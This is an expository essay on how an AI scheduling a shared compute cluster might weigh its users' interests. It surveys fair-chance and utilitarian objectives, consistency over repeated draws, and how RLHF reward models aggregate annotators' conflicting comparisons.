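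Under the quadratic objective, Ben gets a chance of the week only if its value to him, $v$, is above a cut-off. Suppose Ana is certain to get the week, and a small probability $\varepsilon$ is then moved to Ben. Ignoring terms in $\varepsilon^2$, the fall in Ana's squared utility lowers the score by $2\theta\varepsilon$, and the product term raises it by $2v\varepsilon$. The change therefore raises the score if and only if $v$ is greater than $\theta$. With $\theta$ at 0.5, Ben gets a chance only if the week is worth more than half as much to him as to Ana.

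This objective settles some of what Piller left to judgement. In the near-tie case, where Ben's week counts for 0.49 against Ana's 0.51, an AI with $\theta$ at 0.5 gives Ana a 52% chance and loses about 2% of the best total. If Ben wants the week for something trivial, he gets no chance, as Hooker would want. Whatever the value of $v$, this AI loses at most about 9% of the best total in a choice of this kind. A designer who thinks 9% is too much can raise $\theta$. Choosing an acceptable loss and deriving $\theta$ from it is probably easier than asking a committee how much it dislikes variance.

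The objectives also differ in the rescue case. If the five survive with probability $p$ and the one survives otherwise, the quadratic score at $\theta = 0$ is $10p^2 + 10p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The AI therefore saves the five without a lottery, as it does at every other permitted value of $\theta$, and this matches Broome's verdict. The product of all six chances is highest at $p = 5/6$, so an AI that maximizes the product gives the one person a 1/6 chance and saves 4.33 lives on average instead of 5. How the quadratic behaves as groups grow should be interpreted cautiously, though, because Epstein and Segal point out that their theorem covers a population of fixed size and that the parameter could reasonably depend on that size.

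### Concave sums

Oddly, a third member with nothing at stake can change how the quadratic divides the chances between Ana and Ben. Suppose this member's job is safe and their utility is 1 whatever the AI decides. With only Ana and Ben on the committee, the score at $\theta = 0$ was highest when Ana had a 50% chance. With the third member, it is highest when she has a 62.5% chance, because Ana and Ben each also form a pair with that member, and those pairs add $2(u_A + u_B)$ to the score. This addition moves the AI's choice towards the one the plain sum would make.

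Designers who dislike this can use a sum of separate terms. The objective that Grant and colleagues call *generalised utilitarianism* has the form

$$\sum_i z_i\, \phi_i\big(E[u_i]\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the probability that their impartial observer will turn out to be member $i$, and each $\phi_i$ is an increasing function. If the functions are straight lines, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they curve downwards, like a square root, the first bit of expected utility counts for more than later bits and the objective favours equal chances. With square roots and equal weights, the AI gives Ana a 56% chance against Ben's 44% when the week is worth 0.8 to him, with or without the bystander. With logarithms, the ranking is that of the product.

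Epstein and Segal weaken independence for society's ranking, while Grant and colleagues keep it but apply it separately to real lotteries and to lotteries over identities. The curves bend downwards exactly when the observer prefers real chances in life to accidents of birth. They can also differ between members, so the observer can allow for Ben being more nervous about risk than Ana.

It is hard to value equal chances without that preference for real chances. Ma and Safra drop independence altogether and assume only a weak preference for mixing when members disagree. They then add three assumptions: impartiality, a strong form of respect for each person's preferences, and Harsanyi's view that a lottery over identities is as good as a real one. Together, these assumptions again yield the plain utilitarian sum. Within their framework, then, someone who wants the AI to strictly prefer a fair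 coin can't also accept Harsanyi's view of identity lotteries.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Every objective above needs some information that choices between lotteries can't supply, even if only the location of zero. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid this requirement by averaging what the members would choose. If Ana would pick her own week and Ben would pick his, an AI that weights them equally picks each week with probability one half, which amounts to drawing a member at random and doing what that member wants.

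Their own example has two groups of people choosing between $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is worth 0 to everyone. In the first group, 90% of people value $a$ at 1 and the rest at −1. In the second group, 30% value it at 1 and 70% at −1. Adding the groups' average utilities gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a utilitarian always picks $a$. Tripling everyone's utilities in the second group changes the total to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the utilitarian always picks $b$, although nobody's choices have changed. Averaging the choices gives a 60% chance of $a$ in both cases.

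Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey derive the rule from a condition that they also name after Pareto. Whatever numbers are assigned to the options, the AI's choices must produce an average number between the lowest and highest averages that the members' own choices would produce. They prove that, if members are almost never indifferent, only a weighted average of the members' choice probabilities meets this condition for every menu and every set of numbers. The AI therefore has to randomise when members want different things, unless one member has all the weight.

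This differs from the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, and the difference matters when sharing works well. Suppose the split is worth 0.7 to each member. Neither Ana nor Ben would choose it over having the whole week, so the AI never chooses it. Instead it tosses its coin, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, even though both would have preferred the split. Maximizing the product of expected utilities gets this case right, because the split scores 0.49 and the toss scores 0.25.

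## Consistency over time under a fair-chance objective

Suppose an AI that follows the product rule tosses its coin and Ana wins. Giving her the week now would leave her with 1 and Ben with 0, which scores 0. Tossing again would give each of them an even chance, which scores 0.25, so the AI tosses again. It faces the same comparison after every toss, so it never gives anyone the week.

Under the product objective, the AI keeps tossing even if each toss uses up a tenth of the week's remaining value, which leaves about 35% after ten tosses. Ana's win has a product of 0, so any toss with a product above 0 beats it. The quadratic objective with $\theta$ at 0.5 is only a little more sensible. It scores Ana's win at 0.5 and a new toss at 0.75, so the AI keeps tossing as long as each toss uses up less than about 18% of the remaining value.

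Fleurbaey traces this objection to the economists Roger Myerson and Peter Hammond and to Broome. It applies to any objective that strictly prefers dividing the chances and depends only on the chances that remain. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) explain in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that such an objective has an ideal set of chances, and whenever news about the draw moves the members' chances away from that ideal, the objective favors moving them back. An AI that averages a score over final outcomes doesn't have this problem, because if it was willing to toss, it is also willing to accept the result.

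### Remembering the toss

Epstein and Segal reply that the AI is wrong to ignore the earlier coin toss. Ana and Ben had equal claims before the toss, but Ben has now had his chance, so there is no longer a reason to draw again. The AI should therefore score each option by the whole lottery it completes, including the branch that didn't happen. Machina had defended the same approach for individuals whose preferences violate independence. Epstein and Segal think the case for it is much stronger for a group, where earlier chances affect what is fair.

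In the example, the branch that didn't happen is the one where the coin lands tails and Ben gets the week. It had a probability of one half. If the AI now picks an option worth $u_A$ to Ana and $u_B$ to Ben, their expected utilities, counted from before the toss, are $\tfrac12 u_A$ and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u_B$. Their product is

$$\tfrac12 u_A \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u_B\right) = \tfrac14\, u_A (1 + u_B)$$

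The factor of ¼ doesn't affect the ranking, so we can drop it.

| After Ana wins | Forgetful score, $u_A u_B$ | Remembering score, $u_A(1+u_B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the week | 0 | 1 |
| Toss again | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Split the week | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Ben gets the week | 0 | 0 |

The remembering AI gives Ana the week, but it doesn't accept every past draw. If someone had rigged the coin to give Ana a 90% chance, honoring her win would complete a lottery with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, which scores only 0.09. The AI would instead hold a new draw that gives her a 5/9 chance, because 0.9 × 5/9 makes her overall chance one half.

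Epstein and Segal use an example to show the harm that forgetting can do. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3 in total. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7.

After the coin toss decides who gets the health, the plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would instead give the winner 10 and the loser 3, a product of 30, so the forgetful rule selects this change. But judged from before the toss, the change makes both people worse off, because it lowers each person's expected utility from 7 to 6.5. The remembering rule adds 12 times the winner's utility and 2 times the loser's to the product. This gives 172 for the plan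 and 156 for the change, so the rule keeps the plan.

The remembering rule gives a member less weight the better the unrealised branch was for them. This may look harsh, because the unrealised branch was the good one for the loser, so weight shifts towards the winner. But the forgetful rule strongly favours the loser. When the winner has utility 12 and the loser has 2, it counts a small gain for the loser six times as much as the same gain for the winner. The remembering rule counts the two gains equally, as both people would have wanted before the toss.

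### What belongs in the record

The remembering rule keeps the AI dynamically consistent but violates what decision theorists call *consequentialism*, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. An AI that violates independence can't always satisfy both requirements. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) reports that Machina gave up consequentialism while others gave up dynamic consistency. It adds that policymakers who care how decisions are reached may have to give up consequentialism.

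Giving it up means treating situations differently when only their histories differ. Suppose two committees have the same members, options and utilities, but in one of them Ana has just won a coin toss. The remembering AI gives Ana the week in that committee and tosses a coin in the other. Someone who arrives after the toss and sees only the present options can't tell why. I don't find this troubling when the difference is a real draw that both members took part in. We often treat people differently because of past promises, and a past draw seems similar.

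Deciding which events count as draws is harder, because Epstein and Segal leave open both the starting date, as in the eye-colour case, and the starting weights. If Ana's request for the week arrived a second before Ben's, we could call this a fair draw that she won, or start the record afterwards and toss a coin. A designer who starts the record early enough can describe almost any existing advantage as the result of a lottery that everyone once had a chance of winning.

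Remembering chances also differs from making up for bad luck. Suppose the cluster is available for two weeks and utilities add up across them. Each member's expected total is 1 whether the AI tosses a coin each week or tosses once and gives the loser the second week. If the AI planned two separate tosses and Ana won the first, under the remembering rule it still holds the second toss, and Ben may end up with nothing. An AI that forgot the chances but counted what each member had already received would give Ben the second week, since totals of 1 and 1 have a higher product than the expected totals of 1.5 and 0.5 from a second toss. A committee that wants each member to get one week should plan for that before the first toss.

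### When new claimants arrive

The record is more contentious if people join after the draw. Le Blevennec examines a dispute between Broome and Vong about two sailors, A and B, who fall overboard from a ship with only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too.

On Broome's original account, A's chance in the first draw was a substitute for the buoy, so A is out and the captain draws again among the other three. Vong objects that a sailor who falls in late then has twice the overall chance of one who fell in early. Vong would ignore the first draw and start again with all four. The last column gives each sailor's chance as calculated before the first draw, assuming that C and D will fall in.

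| Proposal | Chances in the second draw (A, B, C, D) | Overall chances (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Broome's original account | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Vong | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Weighted draw | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Broome answered that Vong's proposal gives B nothing for winning. If more sailors keep falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Vong replied with a case where B wins a defective buoy, and the captain then finds a good one, throws it to B and gives the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain, so Vong concluded that winning a draw doesn't give the winner a claim to the particular item that was drawn for.

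Le Blevennec reverses the example. If B wins the good buoy and the captain throws him the defective one, B has a reasonable complaint even though both sailors survive. In Vong's version, B doesn't complain because he has done better than he was owed. Le Blevennec accepts that, on this view, B has a claim to the very buoy he won even when the captain finds another just as good.

The weighted draw, which Broome suggested and Le Blevennec defends, lets the winner of a round take over the chances that the losers would have had in the next round. If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B gets a 4/5 chance and the newcomer 1/5. A draw with a single entrant doesn't count. So if the AI assigns Ana the week when nobody else has asked for it, and Ben asks before the week begins, the AI doesn't need to honour Ana's assignment.

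The product of the four overall chances is highest when each is a quarter. A fair-chance objective can therefore rule out Broome's original account, but it ranks Vong's proposal and the weighted draw equally. Its memory only ensures that it follows whichever of the two was planned. Chances alone can't settle whether winning creates a claim.

### Worse however the coin lands

The remembering rule specifies what the AI should do after a toss, so it can't help with a difficulty that arises before any toss, when the record is still empty.

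The product rule scores the toss at 0.25 and the split at 0.16, so the AI tosses. But it would choose the split over Ana's week for certain, and also over Ben's week for certain. It therefore prefers the toss to the split even though it ranks both possible results of the toss below the split. This is a worse violation of state dominance than Diamond's example, where the results were tied.

Fleurbaey gives a larger case, in which climate change will follow one of two scenarios. In one, people at high latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer. In the other, the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. But if everyone has a good enough chance of being on the winning side, nobody's expected utility falls, so a fair-chance objective counts the change as harmless even though it also implies that the result will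 be a catastrophe.

To show why this is irrational, Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the decision-maker's ranking of final outcomes and knows what will happen. In our example, the adviser would recommend the split however the coin was going to land. The AI can work this out without hearing the advice, so it seems odd for it to reject the split.

A forgetful fair-chance AI would also refuse free information. If the coin had already landed, the AI would decline to look at it, because after looking it would choose the split, which it currently ranks below the toss. A remembering AI can safely look, but only because it then sticks to the bet whatever it sees.

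### Limiting Pareto instead

Fleurbaey's rule, which averages the equally distributed equivalent, keeps state dominance and gives up part of the Pareto principle instead. So it picks the split even though Ana and Ben both prefer the toss.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend such limits with a medical example in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. Full sight has a utility of 1, considerable impairment 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65. The first medicine leaves both children considerably impaired. The second gives full sight to one child, with equal chances for each, and leaves the other severely impaired. Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine, so it is better for both ex ante.

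Teresa cares about equality. If she knew who would benefit from the second medicine, she would choose the first, because she thinks the gain to the worse-off child matters more than the slightly higher total. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that since she knows she would make that choice, she should choose the first medicine even though she doesn't know who would benefit from the second.

They also explain why unanimity shouldn't persuade her. If each child had a guardian who knew only the odds, both guardians would ask for the second medicine. Teresa can predict that they would disagree if they knew how things would turn out. Unlike the two duellists, the guardians have made no mistake about the probabilities, but their agreement still depends on ignorance of the outcome.

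The argument is less persuasive for a committee's AI than for Teresa, a stranger using her own resources. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if Adam and Bill had each asked someone to pursue their expected interests, that agent might well have good reason to do what both preferred. Their real-world example falls between these two cases. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits, although some women with undiagnosed cancer would be much worse off. Such officials act partly for the patients and partly for a public that cares how health is distributed. An AI that acts only for Ana and Ben seems much more like an agent, and if they both ask it to gamble, I think it should.

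Limiting Pareto also makes it harder in practice to judge a decision by looking only at the people it affects. The risky mode described earlier finishes both jobs or crashes both, with equal chances. Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from it, and both prefer it to a safe mode worth 0.4 to each of them. An AI that averages the square root of $u_A u_B$ agrees with them. Now suppose a third member joins whose utility is 1 whatever happens. For three people, the equally distributed equivalent is the cube root of the product of their utilities. The safe mode scores about 0.54 and the risky one 0.5, so the AI chooses the safe mode against Ana's and Ben's preferences because of someone the choice doesn't affect. Fleurbaey acknowledges this kind of drawback, and mentions the awkwardness of making today's decisions depend on how well off the dead were.

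### Combining the two concerns

A designer might try to average a fair-chance score with an ex post one. Some economists have proposed such mixtures, and Fleurbaey objects that they combine the faults of both. For example, suppose the AI gives 80% of the weight to the product of expected utilities and 20% to the expected product of final utilities. The toss scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2. The split involves no risk, so it scores 0.16 on both parts, and the AI tosses even though it ranks each result of the toss below the split. If the split were instead worth 0.46 to each member, it would score about 0.21 and the AI would choose it, although both members would still prefer the toss.

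Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, seek a compromise that preserves state dominance. They start from whatever ranking of riskless outcomes a society considers fair, replace each possible outcome of a gamble with its equally distributed equivalent under that ranking, and then evaluate the resulting gamble using people's own attitudes to risk. This accounts for risk attitudes without counting a fair chance as a benefit in itself.

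This approach leaves little room to strengthen the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Zuber extend it to choices between a riskless option and a risky one that leaves everyone equal, require society to follow expected utility theory, and don't let the ranking of riskless outcomes depend on people's attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, society must then always put the worst-off person first. A committee that wanted a milder concern for equality would have to relax one of these requirements.

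One can also keep state dominance and still value the toss by including people's chances in the description of the outcome, as Broome does. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this. If equal chances matter only because they prevent favouritism, an impartial Teresa has no reason to value them.

If equal chances are also fair in themselves, she should compare two outcomes. In the first, both children are impaired and never had a chance of anything better. In the second, one child is sighted and the other is severely impaired, but both had an equal chance of full sight. If she prefers the second outcome, she can give the children the risky medicine without violating dominance. But the earlier problems with Broome's redescription remain.

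### Whether people keep to a fair draw

People asked to divide chances between others often behave like the forgetful AI. In the laboratory experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, one of 20 lottery tickets, ten red and ten blue, would win a prize. Recipient A already held all the red tickets, and subjects divided the blue ones between A and an equally deserving recipient, B. Most subjects gave all ten to B, which made the chances equal.

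Some subjects then learned that the winning ticket was blue and could reallocate the blue tickets. The most common pattern was to give B all the blue tickets at first, then divide them equally once B would otherwise be certain to win. The change gives A a 75% chance of winning overall, because A wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue. The pattern didn't fade with experience, and most subjects had strict preferences.

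This revision changes the odds as well as delaying the result. If the AI tossed again regardless of who won the first toss, Ana and Ben would still have equal chances overall. But in the experiment, subjects could revise the allocation only when a blue ticket won, so revising it tilted the odds towards A.

Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. Subjects might want equal chances overall but be unable to resist changing their plan, in which case they should welcome a way to bind themselves. Or they might be following a simple rule, such as dividing equally whatever tickets are still in play, and see no conflict. Subjects who tended to switch were overrepresented among those who preferred to stay flexible, which seems to fit the second explanation better. About 40% of all subjects strictly preferred to commit in advance, compared with about 30% who preferred flexibility, but many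 of those who chose commitment were unlikely to switch anyway and may just have wanted to avoid entering their choice twice.

In a second test, subjects wrote down in advance what should happen in each case. Many chose the equal initial allocation and also instructed that the blue tickets be divided equally if a blue ticket won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable attachment to the simple rule, even though it undoes the equal chances people started with. They suggest that a society of such people might adopt equal opportunity as a policy and then undermine it by consensus once the winners are known.

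Other evidence gives more support to keeping a draw. In *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*, Trautmann and Van de Kuilen report that a significant share of people favoured a fair process both before and after they learned the result. In their game, as Andreoni and colleagues describe it, chance tilted the outcome towards one of two players, and the players revised their earlier choices at only a modest rate. But each player had money at stake, so self-interest or guesses about the other player could also explain a revision.

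These results matter for a designer who plans to ask the committee what is fair. Ana and Ben may sincerely endorse a toss and later sincerely ask for another, without having changed their minds. The designer would learn this by asking them, before either knows who will win, what the AI should do after each result.

### Draws held in stages

Epstein and Segal's memory rule assumes that the AI treats a lottery held in stages like a single draw with the same overall chances. Members who maximise expected utility do the same, but others may not.

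*Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences* (Dillenberger and Segal, 2024) studies people who would rather have either of two lotteries they consider equally good than a random choice between them. The cautious members described earlier, who value a chance $p$ of an improvement at only $p^2$, have this preference.

Suppose three such members share a good slot on the cluster, worth 1, a middling slot worth 0.25 and a useless one worth 0. Giving each member a one-third chance of each slot seems fair, but all three would be better off if the AI gave one member the middling slot for certain and tossed a coin between the other two for the good slot. In the equal draw, each member has a two-thirds chance of at least the middling slot and a one-third chance of the good one, which they value at 0.25 × 4/9 + 0.75 × 1/9, or about 0.19. With the coin toss, the first member has 0.25, and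 each of the others has a 50% chance of 1, which they also value at 0.25.

Dillenberger and Segal prove that when there are many people and several copies of each good, and everyone dislikes mixtures, an efficient allocation gives nearly every person a lottery with at most two possible prizes. So identical people must receive different lotteries, even if they consider them equally good. They may then suspect that whoever assigned the lotteries had favourites. A preliminary draw for who gets which lottery would remove the suspicion.

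Whether that draw lowers members' valuations depends on how they think about it. Members who combine the probabilities from both stages will again see a one-third chance of each slot, and their valuation will fall back to 0.19. Members who judge each stage separately will see a draw among lotteries worth 0.25 each, so they will value the draw at 0.25 too. Dillenberger and Segal cite experiments that support the second way of thinking more than the first, so for many people the preliminary draw may provide equal treatment without lowering their valuation.

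## From the theorem to reward training on many people's comparisons

So far, a designer has written down Ana's and Ben's utilities and then chosen how to combine them. Some of the first writers to apply Harsanyi's theorem to AI were considering a far larger committee. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the idea that a very powerful AI should pursue what people would want on reflection. People may still want different things after reflecting, so the AI needs some way to combine their wishes. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that the AI has to use a weighted sum.

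The post assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the expected utility axioms. In place of Pareto indifference, it assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. Pareto indifference follows from these assumptions. For example, Ana and Ben are indifferent between the split and the 40–40–20 lottery. If we add a 1% chance of the split to the lottery and a 1% chance of an idle cluster to the split, both members prefer the modified lottery, so the AI must prefer it too. The same holds for any smaller chance, so by continuity the AI can't strictly prefer the split to the original lottery. Swapping the two additions shows that it can't strictly prefer the lottery to the split either.

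The post says people who dislike adding up utilities had "better learn to like it". It argues that equality is valuable only because people are risk-averse, and that their utilities already reflect this. Adding a separate term for equality, like the bonus for the split in the proof, could lead an AI to do something everybody opposes.

One commenter answered that a theorem can't settle this, and that we should ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion which premise they reject. Diamond would reject the premise of expected utility for the AI. Another commenter's bargaining example challenges the same premise. Suppose one person wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn 90% of it into staples. Without the AI they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. If the AI must leave neither of them worse off than the fight would, it can't pick a winner, but it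 can hold an even lottery. It then strictly prefers the lottery to either of its results, which the axioms of expected utility forbid.

Others in the discussion suggested tossing a coin first and building an AI that serves the winner. This gives each person the right chance, but the commenter objected that the AI wouldn't represent what the two of them jointly want. The example also matters for small committees, because at weights of 0.51 and 0.49 Ben gets nothing, so he has a reason to switch the AI off if he has any chance of getting the cluster without it.

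The post also assumes a fixed population. Otherwise people can gain influence by creating or changing other people, much as Ben did by bringing his assistant onto the committee.

### Objections to combining preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, criticises this argument on practical, political and foundational grounds.

The practical criticism is that developers often collect the wrong kind of preference. Suppose they ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. An average of the answers may measure enjoyment well, but it doesn't show whether the model should write the stories. Judgements of harm have a similar problem. If most annotators (the people who judge a model's responses) overlook some form of discrimination, giving everyone equal weight trains the AI to overlook it too.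 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, or that the people most exposed to a harm might count for more. A utilitarian could accept both suggestions, because a rule for combining labels is a tool and need not match the standard of what is right. So this criticism counts against using Harsanyi to justify a plain average of labels, but not against the theorem itself.

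Their political criticism concerns a single AI that optimises for all of humanity. They think the computation would be intractable, that no realistic developer has an incentive to build an impartial system, and that building one would concentrate enormous power. These objections are weak against an AI that schedules one cluster for two people.

The foundational criticism is that people may be unable to compare some options, that comparisons between people need a justification that utility theory can't supply, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each AI system negotiate norms for it, arguing that people can agree on norms more easily than on one scale for every consequence. That seems plausible for Ana and Ben, who might agree to take turns long before they agreed on weights. When negotiations fail and nobody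 else is much affected, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that each party run its own AI. Ana and Ben can't do that because they have only one cluster.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

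1. Annotators see a prompt and two responses, and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools the choices of many annotators.
2. A *reward model* gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The developer assumes that the probability of choosing $y$ over $z$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 implies 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model.
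3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

If all annotators had the same utilities and sometimes made mistakes, the scores would estimate those utilities. When annotators disagree, the fit compromises between them using the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it and half a point for every one they tie with it.

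Suppose that every pair of responses appears equally often and that each response can have any score. If we raise $r(y)$ slightly from its best value, the fit can't improve, so the derivative there is zero. That gives

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of annotators who choose $y$ over $z$. The right side is the Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

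We can apply this to the cluster. Ana and Ben each compare every pair of options many times. Each always chooses the option they prefer, and chooses at random when indifferent.

| Option | Points from Ana | Points from Ben | Total points | Fitted reward | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the week | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.52 | 1 |
| Ben gets the week | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.52 | 1 |
| They split the week | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.8 |
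| The cluster stands idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward ranks the split first, and would do so even if the split were worth only 0.01 to each member, because the members would make the same choices. Although nobody wants the cluster left idle, including that option changes the result. Without it, the other three options would tie at two points each. Near-copies of one answer in the training data can likewise shift the rewards of other answers. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models because these models produce so many paraphrases.

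An AI that maximises expected reward will also sometimes choose an option that both members like less. It scores a coin toss for the week at 1.52 and the split at 1.80, so it picks the split, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. The AI ranks lotteries by expected reward, and its reward isn't a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that it violates Pareto indifference somewhere.

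### A mild majority against a strong minority

Ten people share a larger cluster, and the AI has to schedule maintenance for Monday or Friday. Seven of them prefer Monday by 1 unit each. The other three have long jobs that Monday maintenance would kill, so they prefer Friday by 10 units each. The sum of utilities is therefore higher for Friday by 30 − 7 = 23 units.

Now let them make comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry model describing each person's choices. The seven choose Monday 73.1% of the time and the three almost never do, so Monday's share is

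$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.512$$

and its fitted reward is higher by $\ln(0.512/0.488)$, or about 0.047. Raising the minority's stake from 10 to 1,000 changes almost nothing, because they already choose Friday nearly every time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give the general version of this case, in which the loss to the population can be as large as we like.

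The small lead can still determine the AI's behaviour. With a penalty for straying from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original odds of Monday by $e^{0.047\beta}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If $\beta$ is 100 and the original odds were even, the AI picks Monday about 99% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight the fitted reward gives each annotator, assuming that utilities are linear in a response's features and that the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the reward ranks responses by a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, and each person's weight is the average variance of that person's choices. Someone who chooses 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, and someone who chooses one option 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05. So the people who are surest of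 what they want get the least weight, which would be an odd weighting to choose deliberately.

A better fit to the same data can't solve this in general. If all ten people preferred Monday by 0.047, their choices would also give it 51.2%, and Monday would then be the right answer. Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Paul Gölz and co-authors on the welfare loss this uncertainty can cause. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. For large $\eta$, the best option can have about $\eta$ times the total utility of the Borda winner, or more. No rule that uses only one comparison from each person can guarantee a factor below about $\eta/2$.

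### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each response has its own score, the fit at least respects unanimous preferences between the responses people compared. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the response, because they must score responses nobody has seen yet. Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that scoring from features can make the fit reverse a preference every annotator shares. Their result covers the standard loss (the penalty that training minimises) and a broad family of similar ones.

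*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the counterexample and notes that four responses are enough. The numerical example below is adapted from it. Suppose the reward model scores responses using only their length and accuracy, both measured relative to response C.

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
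| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.012 |

Two of the three annotators add length and accuracy, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. The third prefers shorter responses and ranks them D, C, B, A. All three prefer D to C. But if the reward must be a weighted sum of length and accuracy, the best fit is about 0.33 × length + 0.22 × accuracy, which scores D at −0.0007, slightly below C at 0.

The same two coefficients have to fit all six comparisons. The annotators disagree about every pair except C and D, and those five pairs differ greatly in length. C and D are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the fitted model ranks them wrongly and fits the other five pairs slightly better.

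Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee that the fit respects unanimous preferences. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters, there are responses and three annotators for which the fit reverses a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers.

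Changing the data works better, at least in an idealised case. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two responses differ by the same amount in every comparison, a linear reward respects unanimity as long as at least two annotators want different things. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the size of the differences varies. A developer can make the sizes equal by rescaling each difference before fitting the reward, and in the example above this alone puts D back above C. Covering all directions evenly is harder, and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

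Hollender and Kraiczy think of the voters mainly as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of annotators rarely all agree. Two people often agree, so a committee like Ana and Ben's has more reason to worry about this failure than a developer with thousands of annotators.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the ordinary pooled comparisons and change the loss. The standard loss depends on how confidently the reward model predicts each choice. Their *sign estimator* counts only how many choices the model gets wrong, so it favors a reward model that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible.

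Siding with the majority lets the estimator recover the ranking of options by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an option more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. (The exact condition applies to all the options together.) If two options have the same average utility, these differences cancel and choices split evenly. Raising one option's average pushes its share above half, so the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average. The standard fit can get this ranking wrong even under symmetry.

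The maintenance case isn't symmetric. Monday's average advantage over Friday is −2.3; the advantage is 3.3 above that average for seven people and 7.7 below it for three. The sign estimator follows the 51.2% majority and, like the standard fit, picks Monday, so it doesn't help in the kind of case where the standard fit looks worst.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, each a "digital twin" based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from a public set of Anthropic's training data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth, and checked how well each method recovered that average from simulated choices.

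With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63° away from the true average, where 0° is perfect and 90° is unrelated. The sign estimator reduced this to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs that the reward ranked differently from the true average from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers spread the twins' utilities about 3.5 times as widely around the average, that share fell from 18.2% with the standard fit to 11.2% with the sign estimator. A method that tracks who made each choice and sorts people into two groups beat the standard fit but not the sign estimator, and it did worse with three or five groups.

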